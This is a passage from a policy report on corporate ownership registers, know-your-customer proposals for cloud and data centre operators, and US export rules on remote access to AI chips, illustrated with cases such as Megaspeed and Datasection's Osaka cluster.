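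Export control cases may face a further difficulty because Singapore checks whether the conduct would also be an offence under its own law, and it doesn't enforce US export controls. A request about false declarations or fraud would probably have a better chance than one about a missing BIS licence. For Alder, the officer would need help from Malaysia, whose international cooperation FATF rated only moderately effective in December 2025. Requests to the US can also be slow, and Singapore waited more than a year for help in its Megaspeed investigation.

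The chip seller is worse off than it would have been under the original US Act, when a buyer could hand over a copy of its own report. ACRA tells Singapore companies that they must not show the public their register or any details in it. Even a company's auditors have no right to see it. Birch could not lawfully give the seller its register, although the businessman could presumably still identify himself and provide his own documents.

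Sellers have a better option in Malaysia. A beneficial owner can authorise someone in writing to obtain his entry from the registrar, which charges 20 ringgit, about $5. A chip maker could make this authorisation a condition of every sale to a Malaysian operator. The seller would see only that owner's entry, which contains only what the company filed about him. But the entry might contradict what the buyer had told the seller, and an owner who refused to sign would have to explain why.

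### Malaysia's permit for moving AI chips

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moving them through the country, needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Companies had to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping the chips if they knew, or had reason to suspect, that someone would misuse them. The ministry said the rule was meant to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to its list of strategic goods.

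The permit mainly concerns the goods, their destination and their end user. Applicants under the Act normally supply a statement from the end user on how it will use the goods, but the announcement did not require them to disclose who owned the exporter or the recipient. Malaysian enforcement agencies could look up a local exporter's owners in the company register, but for a foreign recipient they would have to rely on the paperwork or ask another government.

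Alder would have needed a permit to send its servers on to Shenzhen, but not to receive them or to rent them to a customer in Shenzhen while they stayed in Malaysia. The permit requirement would therefore not cover arrangements like INF Tech's use of servers in Jakarta, even if the servers had been in Malaysia.

### The global standard and how accurate the registers are

Both countries' rules follow Recommendation 24 of the FATF, the global standard on company ownership. It calls for authorities to have timely access to accurate information on beneficial owners and lets each country decide whether to give the public access. FATF revised the recommendation in 2022. Countries must now combine several sources of ownership information and assess the risks from both their own companies and foreign companies with sufficient links to the country, according to *Legal Persons Risk Assessment (LPRA)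 2024* (2024) by Labuan FSA, the regulator of Malaysia's offshore financial centre. FATF relies on peer pressure because it cannot fine countries, but a bad review can make foreign banks more reluctant to deal with a country.

FATF rated Singapore "partially compliant" with this recommendation in May 2026. About 91 percent of companies and limited liability partnerships had reported their controllers to the central register, but ACRA had audited the ownership information of fewer than 1 percent. ACRA relies on corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients, to identify the owners correctly. It did not inspect 45 percent of these providers during the review period, and it considered all of the uninspected ones low or medium-low risk. FATF concluded that the accuracy of the information was "questionable".

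It did not publish an error rate, which would have required checking a random sample of entries against independent evidence. The closest figure is a count of visibly incomplete entries. In December 2024, 4,165 companies, about 1 percent of the register, had named only foreign corporations as their controllers. FATF treats this as a defect because it wants to know which individual controls each company. An exporter applying the headquarters test might find such an entry more useful than a person's name and passport number, because it could point to the ultimate parent.

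FATF's report also describes a case that shows how false entries can persist. ACRA learned in 2021, from information it received, that someone had misused one person's identity to make them a nominee director of more than 200 companies, most of them owned by foreigners. ACRA's systems had not flagged the person's directorships. The firm that filed the papers had falsely listed this person as a director, shareholder or beneficial owner. The firm lost its registration in 2021, but the court case was still unresolved when FATF reported.

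Enforcement has increased. ACRA began prosecuting 312 companies in 2024 for failing to file their beneficial owners. From 2021 to 2024 it cancelled the registrations of six service providers that had knowingly filed inaccurate information. Six individuals also faced prosecution, and five received fines of between 2,400 and 27,000 Singapore dollars. FATF called for more independent checking of entries on owners and nominees.

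The Singapore government stressed the more favourable parts of the review. The Ministry of Finance's *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026) notes that the country qualified for "regular follow-up", the lighter form of monitoring. Sylvia Lim, an opposition member of parliament, asked the Ministry of Law what it would do about the findings on ownership. ACRA's June 2025 guidance was still current in July 2026, according to ACRA's *RORC, ROND & RONS guidance*.

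FATF rated Malaysia "largely compliant" with Recommendation 24, a better rating than Singapore's, but it rated both countries "moderate" for how well their systems work in practice. FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) says the arrangements still need improvement to meet investigators' needs. Bernama, the national news agency, reports that Malaysian banks and other regulated firms have trouble identifying beneficial owners and obtaining accurate, current information about them. These firms have trouble even though they can already apply to see the register, so giving chip sellers the same access would not by itself tell the sellers who owns a buyer.

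Malaysia has three years from December 2025 to carry out FATF's main recommendations. The *Labuan Companies (Amendment) Act 2025* (Parliament of Malaysia, 2025) rewrote the ownership rules for companies in Labuan, the country's offshore centre. These companies have a separate register, so an investigator tracing an operator through Labuan would have to consult both that register and the one for other Malaysian companies.

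### Public access in Britain and privacy in the EU

Since 2016, anyone has been able to look up a British company's "people with significant control" online, free of charge. The threshold is more than 25 percent, as in Singapore. The register hides home addresses and full dates of birth, but it shows each person's name, nationality and country of residence, and whether the stake is above 25, above 50 or at least 75 percent. An exporter could use these bands to apply a majority test, although a stake of exactly 50 percent, which the Affiliates Rule would cover, falls in the lowest band.

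For years the British registrar accepted almost any filing. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness analysed the register and found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two, and five people who supposedly controlled more than 6,000 companies between them. The UK Parliament gave the registrar powers to question and reject filings in 2023, and owners and directors have had to start verifying their identity since November 2025. These changes should remove the very young children listed as owners, but not the nominees. Outsiders could find the errors in the British register because they could download all of it, which nobody outside the government can do with Singapore's.

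In 2018 the European Union required its members to open their ownership registers to the public. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement on 22 November 2022 in two cases against Luxembourg's register, one brought by a company, Sovim, and the other by an individual. The court held that general public access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection. It reasoned that anyone could use the entries to build a picture of a person's wealth and investments. Once the data were online, others could copy and spread them, and the owner would find it very hard to prevent abuse.

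The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify some interference, but not access for people with no connection to that aim. The EU had argued that a "legitimate interest" in the information was hard to define, but the court said this didn't justify giving everyone access. It recognised that journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering have such an interest, as do people likely to do business with a company. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, closed their registers to the public within days.

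A 2024 EU directive replaced public access to beneficial ownership registers with access for people who can show a legitimate interest, and gave member states until July 2026 to implement this. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups working on financial crime qualify. So does a business that is about to deal with a company and wants to avoid a link to money laundering or terrorist financing. A chip seller might therefore qualify, but concern about US export controls alone might not be enough.

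The court's reasoning is persuasive for a family that owns a company and doesn't want burglars or kidnappers to know its wealth, but less so for the information that US export law requires. The headquarters test depends on where a company's ultimate parent is based, and a corporation has a much weaker claim to privacy than a person. Singapore could publish the corporate controllers in its register and keep individuals' names, passport numbers and home addresses confidential. A seller would then have seen that Cedar Group controlled Birch. The reform would not have helped if Cedar's owners had used an individual as a nominee.

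### Whether registers change behaviour

Even an inaccurate register might deter people from hiding behind companies, because a false filing is a crime that is easier to prove than smuggling. The evidence for this is mixed and concerns money laundering and property, not chips.

Scottish limited partnerships had become popular with money launderers in the former Soviet Union by the mid-2010s. Britain required them to disclose their controllers from June 2017. Global Witness found that new registrations then fell to about 80 percent below their late-2015 peak. But the decline began before the requirement, journalists were exposing the partnerships at the same time, and the analysis had no comparison group. Some of the business may also have moved to other kinds of company.

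From 2016 the US agency FinCEN required title insurers to report the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage in certain counties. Studies of this rule have a stronger design because they can compare those counties with others. Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala found that such purchases by companies fell by about 70 percent. Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi later found little or no effect, and suggested that weak checking and enforcement were part of the reason.

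The same three researchers did find an effect in Britain, which has required overseas companies that own property to register their beneficial owners since 2022. Property purchases by companies based in tax havens fell. Unlike most company registers, Britain's has a practical sanction, because an overseas company that fails to register cannot properly sell or mortgage its property. Similarly, a chip seller or a government could refuse to supply an operator until it had registered its beneficial owners.

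### Megaspeed in the two registers

Singapore's disclosure rules required Megaspeed, as a private Singapore company, to report its controllers throughout the period when it was buying Nvidia chips, unless it qualified for an exemption. Nothing in the public record suggests that it did. Its entry should have listed Alice Huang until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to Swiftdata.

After that, Megaspeed's entry could lawfully have named only Swiftdata. To avoid duplication, Singapore leaves out an owner who controls a company only through another Singapore company that keeps its own register, so anyone who owned or controlled Swiftdata would have appeared in Swiftdata's entry. But if Huang also had direct influence over Megaspeed, for example by regularly directing its board, Megaspeed should have listed her as well. The government has not published the two companies' filings. Comparing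 them with the Home Affairs ministry's later description of Huang as a key controller would show whether the companies had reported her correctly.

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, provides a second record of the same facts. Malaysia accepts only natural persons as beneficial owners, so from 2024 Speedmatrix had to trace its ownership through Megaspeed and Swiftdata and name the individuals at the top. If its entry named one person and Swiftdata's named another, at least one filing was probably wrong or out of date. Comparing the entries would take little work, but officials in the two countries would have to exchange them, and neither registrar is required to make the comparison routinely.

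Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary with a charge over Speedmatrix's equipment, would not necessarily have appeared in either register. As a customer and creditor, it would have counted as a controller in Singapore only if its agreements also gave it significant influence, such as a veto. The registers also would not have shown that many of Megaspeed's executives worked in China. They include controllers' home addresses, but a chief executive isn't listed as a controller merely for running the company.

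Singapore's police could read Megaspeed's and Swiftdata's entries throughout their investigation, but no ownership record could tell them where the servers had gone.

### A register of computing infrastructure

A register designed for data centres could connect a company's owners to its machines. The EU already has a simple version. Since 2024, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment (enough for about 50 eight-chip servers) have had to report to a European energy database every year. The operator gives the data centre's municipality, floor area and power capacity, and the names of its owner and operator.

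The scheme is meant to save energy. The EU publishes only combined figures for each country. The scheme records a data centre's immediate owner but not its beneficial owner or ultimate parent, and it doesn't record which chips are inside or who rents them. A data centre that leases space to 20 operators could file a complete report without identifying the operator that matters to BIS.

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed an international register of AI chips in 2024. Combined with ownership data, it could list each operator's beneficial owners, ultimate parent and parent's headquarters, along with its sites and the serial numbers of the chips at each one. Sellers would report what they had shipped, and operators what they had received. If the two reports didn't match, an official would know how many chips to ask about without waiting for a journalist to investigate. Company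 registers don't offer this cross-check because they rely largely on what each company reports about itself.

In Megaspeed's case, the register could have shown which declared sites lacked the power to run the imported hardware. It could also have shown when a serial number registered in Malaysia appeared in a loan filing in Shanghai. It would not have stopped an operator from registering a dummy server under a real serial number.

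Operators would reasonably object that a list of where the world's most valuable chips are, and who owns them, would be useful to thieves and foreign spies. The authorities could limit this risk by letting a seller ask a narrow question, such as whether an operator's ultimate parent has its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country, and answering only yes, no or unknown. The seller could then apply the headquarters test without seeing anyone's passport or the address of a cluster. An answer of "unknown" would be a red flag under BIS's existing guidance.

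A purely national register could not be used to track chips after they left the country. Malaysia could reduce this problem by recording serial numbers on its export permits and passing them to the destination country, but that would work only for shipments whose owners had applied for a permit.

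## Proposals to make cloud and data centre operators identify their customers

An ownership register cannot show who rents an operator's servers. INF Tech used servers in Jakarta without owning any part of the Indonesian company that provided them, and Tencent reportedly did much the same in Japan. The operator is in the best position to identify such customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to do so, but the rule never became binding. BIS has since attached customer checks to some chip licences, and the House of Representatives has passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access directly.

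### What banks do and what an operator would do

Know-your-customer (KYC) duties come from banking, where governments use them against money laundering and terrorist financing. Most of the same steps would apply to an operator that rents out AI servers.

| Step | A bank | An operator of AI servers |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Records the customer's name and address | Records the same, plus the source of payment and where the customer will log in from |
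| Verify | Checks a passport or company papers | Checks company papers against a public register |
| Find the beneficial owner | Asks who owns 25 percent or more, and who manages the company | Asks the same, and also where the ultimate parent has its headquarters |
| Monitor | Looks for payments that don't fit the customer's business | Compares chip use and login locations with the stated purpose |
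| Report | Sends suspicious activity reports to FinCEN | Reports to BIS or another agency |

Monitoring customers would be harder for an operator than for a bank. A bank can see the amount of each payment and who receives it. An operator knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but usually not what the customer is computing, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see this. US law protects banks from lawsuits by customers they report, and operators would probably want similar protection.

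The banking rules took a long time to work. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), US regulators did not enforce the first reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers split their money between days or accounts, a practice known as structuring. US law now makes structuring a crime in itself.

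### Egan and Heim's scheme for the largest users

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out how know-your-customer (KYC) checks for AI could operate, an idea Microsoft had already suggested. They wanted to close a gap in the export controls, which restricted buying advanced chips but not renting them. They also wanted the government to know which developers, including American companies, were building the most powerful models.

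Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which a bill in Congress had proposed in July 2023. They argued that renting out chips gives the United States more control than selling them. Nobody can recall a chip once it has reached China, but a provider can cut off a customer at any time and knows how much computing power each one uses. A ban would also take business from American providers and push China towards its own technology.

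Egan and Heim's checks would apply only above a threshold, set as a total number of computing operations. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out this total without looking at a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. A provider would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off a customer that reached it without passing the checks. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less or far more than the threshold.

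A customer using all 5,000 B200 chips in Datasection's Osaka cluster could match the computation used to train GPT-4 in about 51 days, well within the three-year term of Datasection's contract. This assumes that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as outside estimates suggest, and that the customer achieved 40 percent of each chip's maximum speed, which is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training.

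Above the threshold, a provider would collect the customer's incorporation papers, the names of its directors and board members, and the name, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner. It would ask what the computing power was for and, "where relevant", investigate anyone the customer was subletting it to. The government would define high-risk profiles, which might include strong links to a country of concern or unclear funding, and providers would have to report customers that matched. Only companies on the Entity List would need a licence. A company like Tencent was not on that list, so it would have appeared in a report but could have kept its servers.

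A new unit in the Commerce Department would set and revise the threshold, carry out spot checks and impose penalties. Egan and Heim also suggested rewards for whistleblowers, as in banking. They hoped to use the US ownership register, which was due to open a few months later, to expose shell companies. The Treasury has since exempted every American company from the register, so providers would have to do more of the checking themselves.

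### How well the threshold has held up

Developers can now train strong models with much less computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and its published figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, roughly a sixth of GPT-4's total. The Osaka cluster could have completed that training in eight or nine days. If providers had to check customers only when a single training run reached GPT-4's total, the provider would not have had to check this customer.

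A lower threshold would catch more such models but require more checks. In 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Egan and Heim had expected their threshold to capture only a handful at first. They foresaw this problem and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, but the government would still have to choose between missing efficient developers and checking many ordinary ones.

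In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify any customer that rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, ask about its business purpose and be able to shut down its work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought that focusing on the largest models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

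For export controls, it may be simpler to count all the computing power a customer rents over a period, whatever its use. The provider would not have to distinguish training from everyday use, and a company that trained ten efficient models would be as visible as one that trained a single large model.

### The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal

Commerce's proposal began as a measure against hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks from them and moved on before investigators could obtain records. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign customers. The White House (2021) told Congress that the order was a further step in a national emergency over hacking declared in 2015. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added duties concerning foreign resellers and the training of large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's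 *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in one draft rule.

The proposed rule would have covered any US person selling infrastructure as a service, including US resellers. A company formed under US law counts as a US person regardless of who owns it. RiCloud AI, whose parent is in Shenzhen, would therefore have had to identify its foreign cloud customers. The proposal did not treat a US provider's foreign subsidiaries as US providers.

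Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal had no minimum size, and it covered free trials. It also covered a wide range of internet services, such as proxy servers and the networks that deliver web pages quickly. A provider would have recorded each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would also have had to form "a reasonable belief" about who the customer really was, by checking documents or by other means. It would have kept the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

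The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. A provider renting servers to the invented operator Alder Compute would have had to name the businessman in Shenzhen who owned Alder through Cedar Group, but not Cedar itself. It would have had to find out about Cedar separately to apply the headquarters test. No individual owns 25 percent of Tencent, so the provider's record of it might have listed only senior managers.

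### Resellers and reports on AI training

A US provider could have sold to a foreign reseller only if the reseller had its own written identification programme. The provider would have had to send Commerce a copy within ten days of a request and certify the programme every year. It would also have had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had failed to correct a problem.

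These duties concerned the reseller's procedures, so its customers' names would generally have stayed in its own files, and a US investigator might have had to go through a foreign government to get them. This would still have been better than a reseller keeping no records, which was the problem Commerce had described in relation to hackers.

A US provider that knew of a foreign customer's project to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks would have had 15 days to report it to Commerce. The report would have included the names of the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's arrangements for protecting the finished model. Foreign resellers would have reported through their US provider.

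Commerce left the technical threshold for a later rule. Biden's order had set an interim threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At the precision used above, such a cluster would need about 44,000 B200 chips, nearly nine times as many as Datasection's Osaka cluster. Under the interim threshold, a foreign company could have trained a model the size of GPT-4 on a rented American cluster without anyone having to report it.

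### Objections and present status

Commerce asked for views in September 2021 and received 21 comments. Many respondents supported identity checks in principle, but some thought skilled hackers would evade them. Others warned that the government's power to restrict particular accounts or countries would send foreign customers to providers elsewhere. Small companies had particular reason to worry about the burden of the draft that Commerce later published. i2Coalition, a trade group for cloud, hosting and domain name companies, noted in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members are small or medium-sized.

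Commerce refused to exempt small providers because a hacker could attack from any of them. It offered to let resellers adopt their suppliers' customer identification programmes, and to exempt providers that had their own good systems for detecting abuse. Covering small providers was sensible for hacking, which can be done from one cheap server, but it is less relevant to AI chips because the customers of concern rent thousands of them.

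President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the proposed duties on foreign resellers and AI training. The 2021 order is still in force, so Commerce could in principle finalise the requirement for US providers to check their customers' identities. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the proposed rule as not enacted.

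### The data centre validated end user programme

BIS tried a voluntary approach in October 2024. Under its validated end user programme, a data centre abroad can apply for approval once and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes this as a streamlined process, subject to security conditions, for places where chips need a licence. In return, the operator gives the US government information that it might refuse to give a supplier or publish in its accounts. An application covers:

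- the operator's ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures
- its dealings with governments and armed forces
- the chips it wants, where it will install them and what they are for
- its current and potential customers
- its physical security, cybersecurity and controls on remote access
- its record-keeping and its consent to visits by US officials

Several US agencies review the application and can compare it with intelligence that chip sellers don't have. The identities of the operator's clients also remain confidential. Operators have a reason to apply only if they would otherwise face slow or uncertain licensing. An operator with something to hide will look for a supplier that asks for less information.

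The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 enlarged the programme. It created a "universal" status that let companies from the United States and 18 close partners build in many countries under one approval, and a "national" status that limited the computing power other companies could install in each country. It also added a certificate for buyers in the partner countries, including Japan. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), which reproduces the text, the buyer had to promise not to rent out the chips for training certain very large models for companies headquartered outside that group. The owner of the chips had to sign, so if a lessor owned the servers, its signature would have been little evidence of what the operator knew about its customers.

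BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with it. It sent a final rule to replace it to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The official agenda had described the replacement as "a more streamlined framework", while PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026) describes a draft that would have required US approval for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide.

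The formal rescission of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 ended the rule's additions to the programme, including the universal and national statuses. The original programme should survive, because BIS created it in a separate rule three months before the Diffusion Rule. It may also become more useful, because operators in countries that now face licence requirements have a reason to seek standing approval. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule restored earlier requirements for several groups of countries, including Vietnam and much of the Middle East, and added Malaysia and four others.

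### The January 2026 conditions on chips for China

BIS made customer screening a condition of sale in January 2026, when it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and began to consider them case by case. The Chinese recipient must screen its customers, and the conditions also require a list of remote users who are based in China or seven other places, or whose parent company is. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The computing power of a given chip model sold to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive.

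Asking where users are headquartered avoids the weakness in the 2024 proposal's definition of a beneficial owner. BIS wants to know which company is behind an account, and a list of shareholders and their passports might not reveal that.

The main weakness is enforcement. A data centre operator in China has to keep out the Chinese military's contractors on behalf of a foreign government, and US officials have few ways to check whether it does. Chinese law also restricts companies from giving data to foreign law enforcement agencies without permission. The most practical sanction is to refuse the operator's next licence, which is effective only while the operator wants more American chips.

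Under these conditions, for most of 2026 a seller had to list remote users for H200s going to Shanghai, but usually not for more powerful Blackwell chips going to Malaysia, even though the same Chinese company might rent them there.

### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over renting chips through the cloud. The law behind the export controls covers exports, reexports and transfers, and a company that logs in to a server from abroad does none of these. The bill would add remote access. It does not require identity checks, but a provider could hardly obey a ban or a licence requirement for certain foreign users without identifying its users.

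The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but lapsed when that Congress ended. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will also lapse and have to be reintroduced. Meanwhile, BIS has used its existing power over chips to restrict those going to data centres with large Chinese customers.

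Other bills deal with parts of the problem. Cotton's Chip Security Act would require checks on where chips are, but not on who rents them. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would reward people who report export control violations. An employee of an operator or reseller may well know of a customer whose name appears in no document, so rewards could usefully supplement identity checks.

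### Cost, privacy and false identities

Commerce estimated that its 2024 proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide because Commerce did not know how many resellers there were, and estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The highest figure comes to about $93,000 per company. This might be a serious expense for a small web host with thousands of cheap accounts. For an operator like Datasection, with one contract worth $135 million a year, it would be less than 0.1 percent of revenue. The cost is therefore a good reason to set a minimum size, but a weak reason not to check large users of AI chips.

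The strength of the privacy objection also depends on whom the checks cover. Commerce's draft would have applied to someone abroad renting a small server to publish a blog or run a proxy, who might have good reason to fear disclosure to a government. A company renting thousands of chips has a weaker claim to anonymity, and it has usually given its bank much of the same information. Its trade secrets are a stronger concern, which Egan and Heim address by having providers use billing data and the type of cluster ordered, without looking at code or training data. Operators would still hold passport details and customer lists that thieves and spies would want.

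False identities are harder to deal with because a front company with real documents and a nominee owner can pass most of the checks that banks make, and operators have less experience than banks of catching one. Large orders offer some protection because customers usually negotiate them with a sales team over weeks, ask for particular hardware and pay sums that a front company rarely has. Asking where the money comes from may tell an operator more than examining a passport. Such checks are likely to stop careless buyers and make evasion harder for determined ones. If a buyer lies, they also give prosecutors a signed false statement to use.

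A customer can also divide its work among providers so that each sees only a small account. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share customer information, possibly with cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers they have in common. Because competitors who exchange customer lists may break antitrust law, Egan and Heim want the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to publish guidance first. Splitting a training run across data centres slows it down, because chips in different data centres exchange data much more slowly than chips in the same one. Splitting makes little difference to a company that only wants to run finished models.

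### Losing customers to providers elsewhere

If identity checks were required only of American providers, customers who wanted secrecy could rent from a company in another country. Egan and Heim acknowledge this risk and recommend agreements with other countries, starting with those that have many data centres. They note that Japan, one of the most important of these, saw no need for further AI regulation at the time.

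The United States can also make customer checks a condition of supplying Nvidia chips, which most foreign providers want. The condition would apply wherever the operator is based, so it would cover companies in Tokyo or Kuala Lumpur that a rule for US providers would miss. It would not affect data centres that use only Chinese chips, and the United States will have less leverage over other operators as those chips improve.

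Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly shifting some spending to Chinese suppliers in December 2026 in response to limits on what they could rent. Such limits would drive away far more business than an identity check. A check with no ban attached would mainly drive away customers that cannot risk being identified, and a government would not mind losing some of them.

### Datasection's reseller under each design

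Datasection sold its computing power to NowNaw, a small private company in Tokyo, which supplied it to the client that the Financial Times identified as Tencent.

| Design | Would it have bound Datasection? | Would it have shown who was behind NowNaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's 2024 proposal | No | Only to NowNaw, in most cases |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Only if Japan had adopted it | Yes, if Datasection investigated the sublet |
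| Validated end user programme | Only if Datasection had applied | Probably, to the US government |
| January 2026 conditions | No, they cover chips going to China | Yes, if the seller had to list remote users |

Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* points out that the 2024 proposal did not "on its face" apply to providers outside the United States. If Datasection had been an American company, NowNaw would have counted as a foreign reseller and would have had to identify Tencent and keep a record. Datasection would have certified that NowNaw had a procedure for doing so. Neither company would have had to give Tencent's name to the Commerce Department unless Tencent trained a model above the reporting threshold, and the Osaka cluster was too small to reach that threshold under Biden's interim definition.

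Egan and Heim's scheme would have worked better, because the contract was far above their threshold and NowNaw was obviously subletting. But the words "where relevant" let the provider decide how far to look. A clearer rule would require the operator to name every company that uses more than a set share of a cluster, however many resellers are in between.

Datasection would have gained little from the validated end user programme. Exports to Japan did not require a licence, so the company could already buy the chips, and applying would have meant telling the US government about a client that wanted to stay anonymous.

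Datasection could have complied with any of these designs without investigating, since it had built the cluster at the client's request. It withheld the client's name because it had promised confidentiality. Such promises usually exempt disclosures that the law requires, so a reporting duty would have let Datasection give a regulator the name without breaking its contract.

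## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre abroad that rents large amounts of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. An operator that wants more chips therefore has to find out who its large customers are and who owns them, though it does not have to publish this information. BIS introduced this check without waiting for Congress or finishing the 2024 proposal.

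### The position before the rule

For nearly 18 years BIS had treated rented computing power as a service outside the EAR, which cover goods, software and technology. In January 2009 it advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to them. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shenzhen could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that nobody could have shipped to it without a licence. The main limits were the end-use controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence.

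In its comments on the October 2023 chip rules, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised BIS against controls on American cloud services for Chinese customers. One of its reasons was that the headquarters test already covered the case it considered most worrying, data centres abroad that belong to Chinese cloud companies. But the test did not cover arrangements like INF Tech's use of servers in Jakarta, where only the customer was Chinese.

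### How section 744.24 works

In section 744.24 of the EAR, BIS now controls the supply of hardware to certain data centres. Anyone who exports or reexports covered items, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the items will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. TPP is the measure of computing power in US export controls. Renting out a server is still not an export, and Wiley describes the 2009 position as materially narrowed but not entirely overturned.

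Outside the United States, the rule applies based on where the customer is headquartered, not where the data centre is, so a data centre in Osaka or Frankfurt can be covered. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in arms-embargoed countries. Data centres in the United States are not covered, because chips delivered there have not been exported, so a Chinese company can still rent a cluster in San Jose without triggering the rule.

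The rule covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Under most export controls, a foreign-made product is not subject to the EAR if it contains only a small share of US content. Morrison Foerster notes that this allowance does not apply to the items covered by the rule, so a server maker in Taiwan cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a larger machine.

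"Knowledge" has its usual meaning in the EAR, which includes awareness of a high probability. The access can also be indirect. If an operator rents its servers to a reseller and knows that the reseller's client is in Shenzhen, the client's access still counts.

Under this wording, the licence requirement applies to everything going into the data centre, not only to the chips the Chinese customer will use. If an operator in Tokyo with 10,000 chips rented 800 H100s to a Shenzhen company and wanted to buy another 500 chips for a Japanese hospital, the supplier would need a licence for those 500 too.

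The rule also covers later changes of use. An operator might buy chips in 2027 for customers in Japan and take on a large Chinese client in 2028. Even if the chips do not move, a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer, so whoever makes the change, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must first obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to someone who was not involved in the original purchase, such as a company that later buys the data centre.

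BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The text uses "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official documents, but BIS applies the new term to the same chips as before.

### How many chips make up the threshold

A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The figures below are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds.

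| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |
| B300 | 54,000 to 60,000, depending on the version | About 200 to 220 | 26 to 28 |

At the price in Datasection's Osaka contract, 334 B200s would cost about $9 million a year. Few customers spend that much without talking to a sales team, so most operators should be able to recognise the accounts that reach the threshold. But the threshold is low for the industry. The 95 H100 servers need about 1 megawatt before cooling, and in May 2025 BIS recommended additional scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more.

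The threshold is also much lower than the one Egan and Heim proposed in 2023. If its chips run at 40 percent of their maximum speed, a customer just below 12 million TPP would need about four months to match the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3, and a little over two years to match GPT-4's. BIS wanted a level at which a company could train or run advanced models, and the DeepSeek figure suggests that the level is not too low for that.

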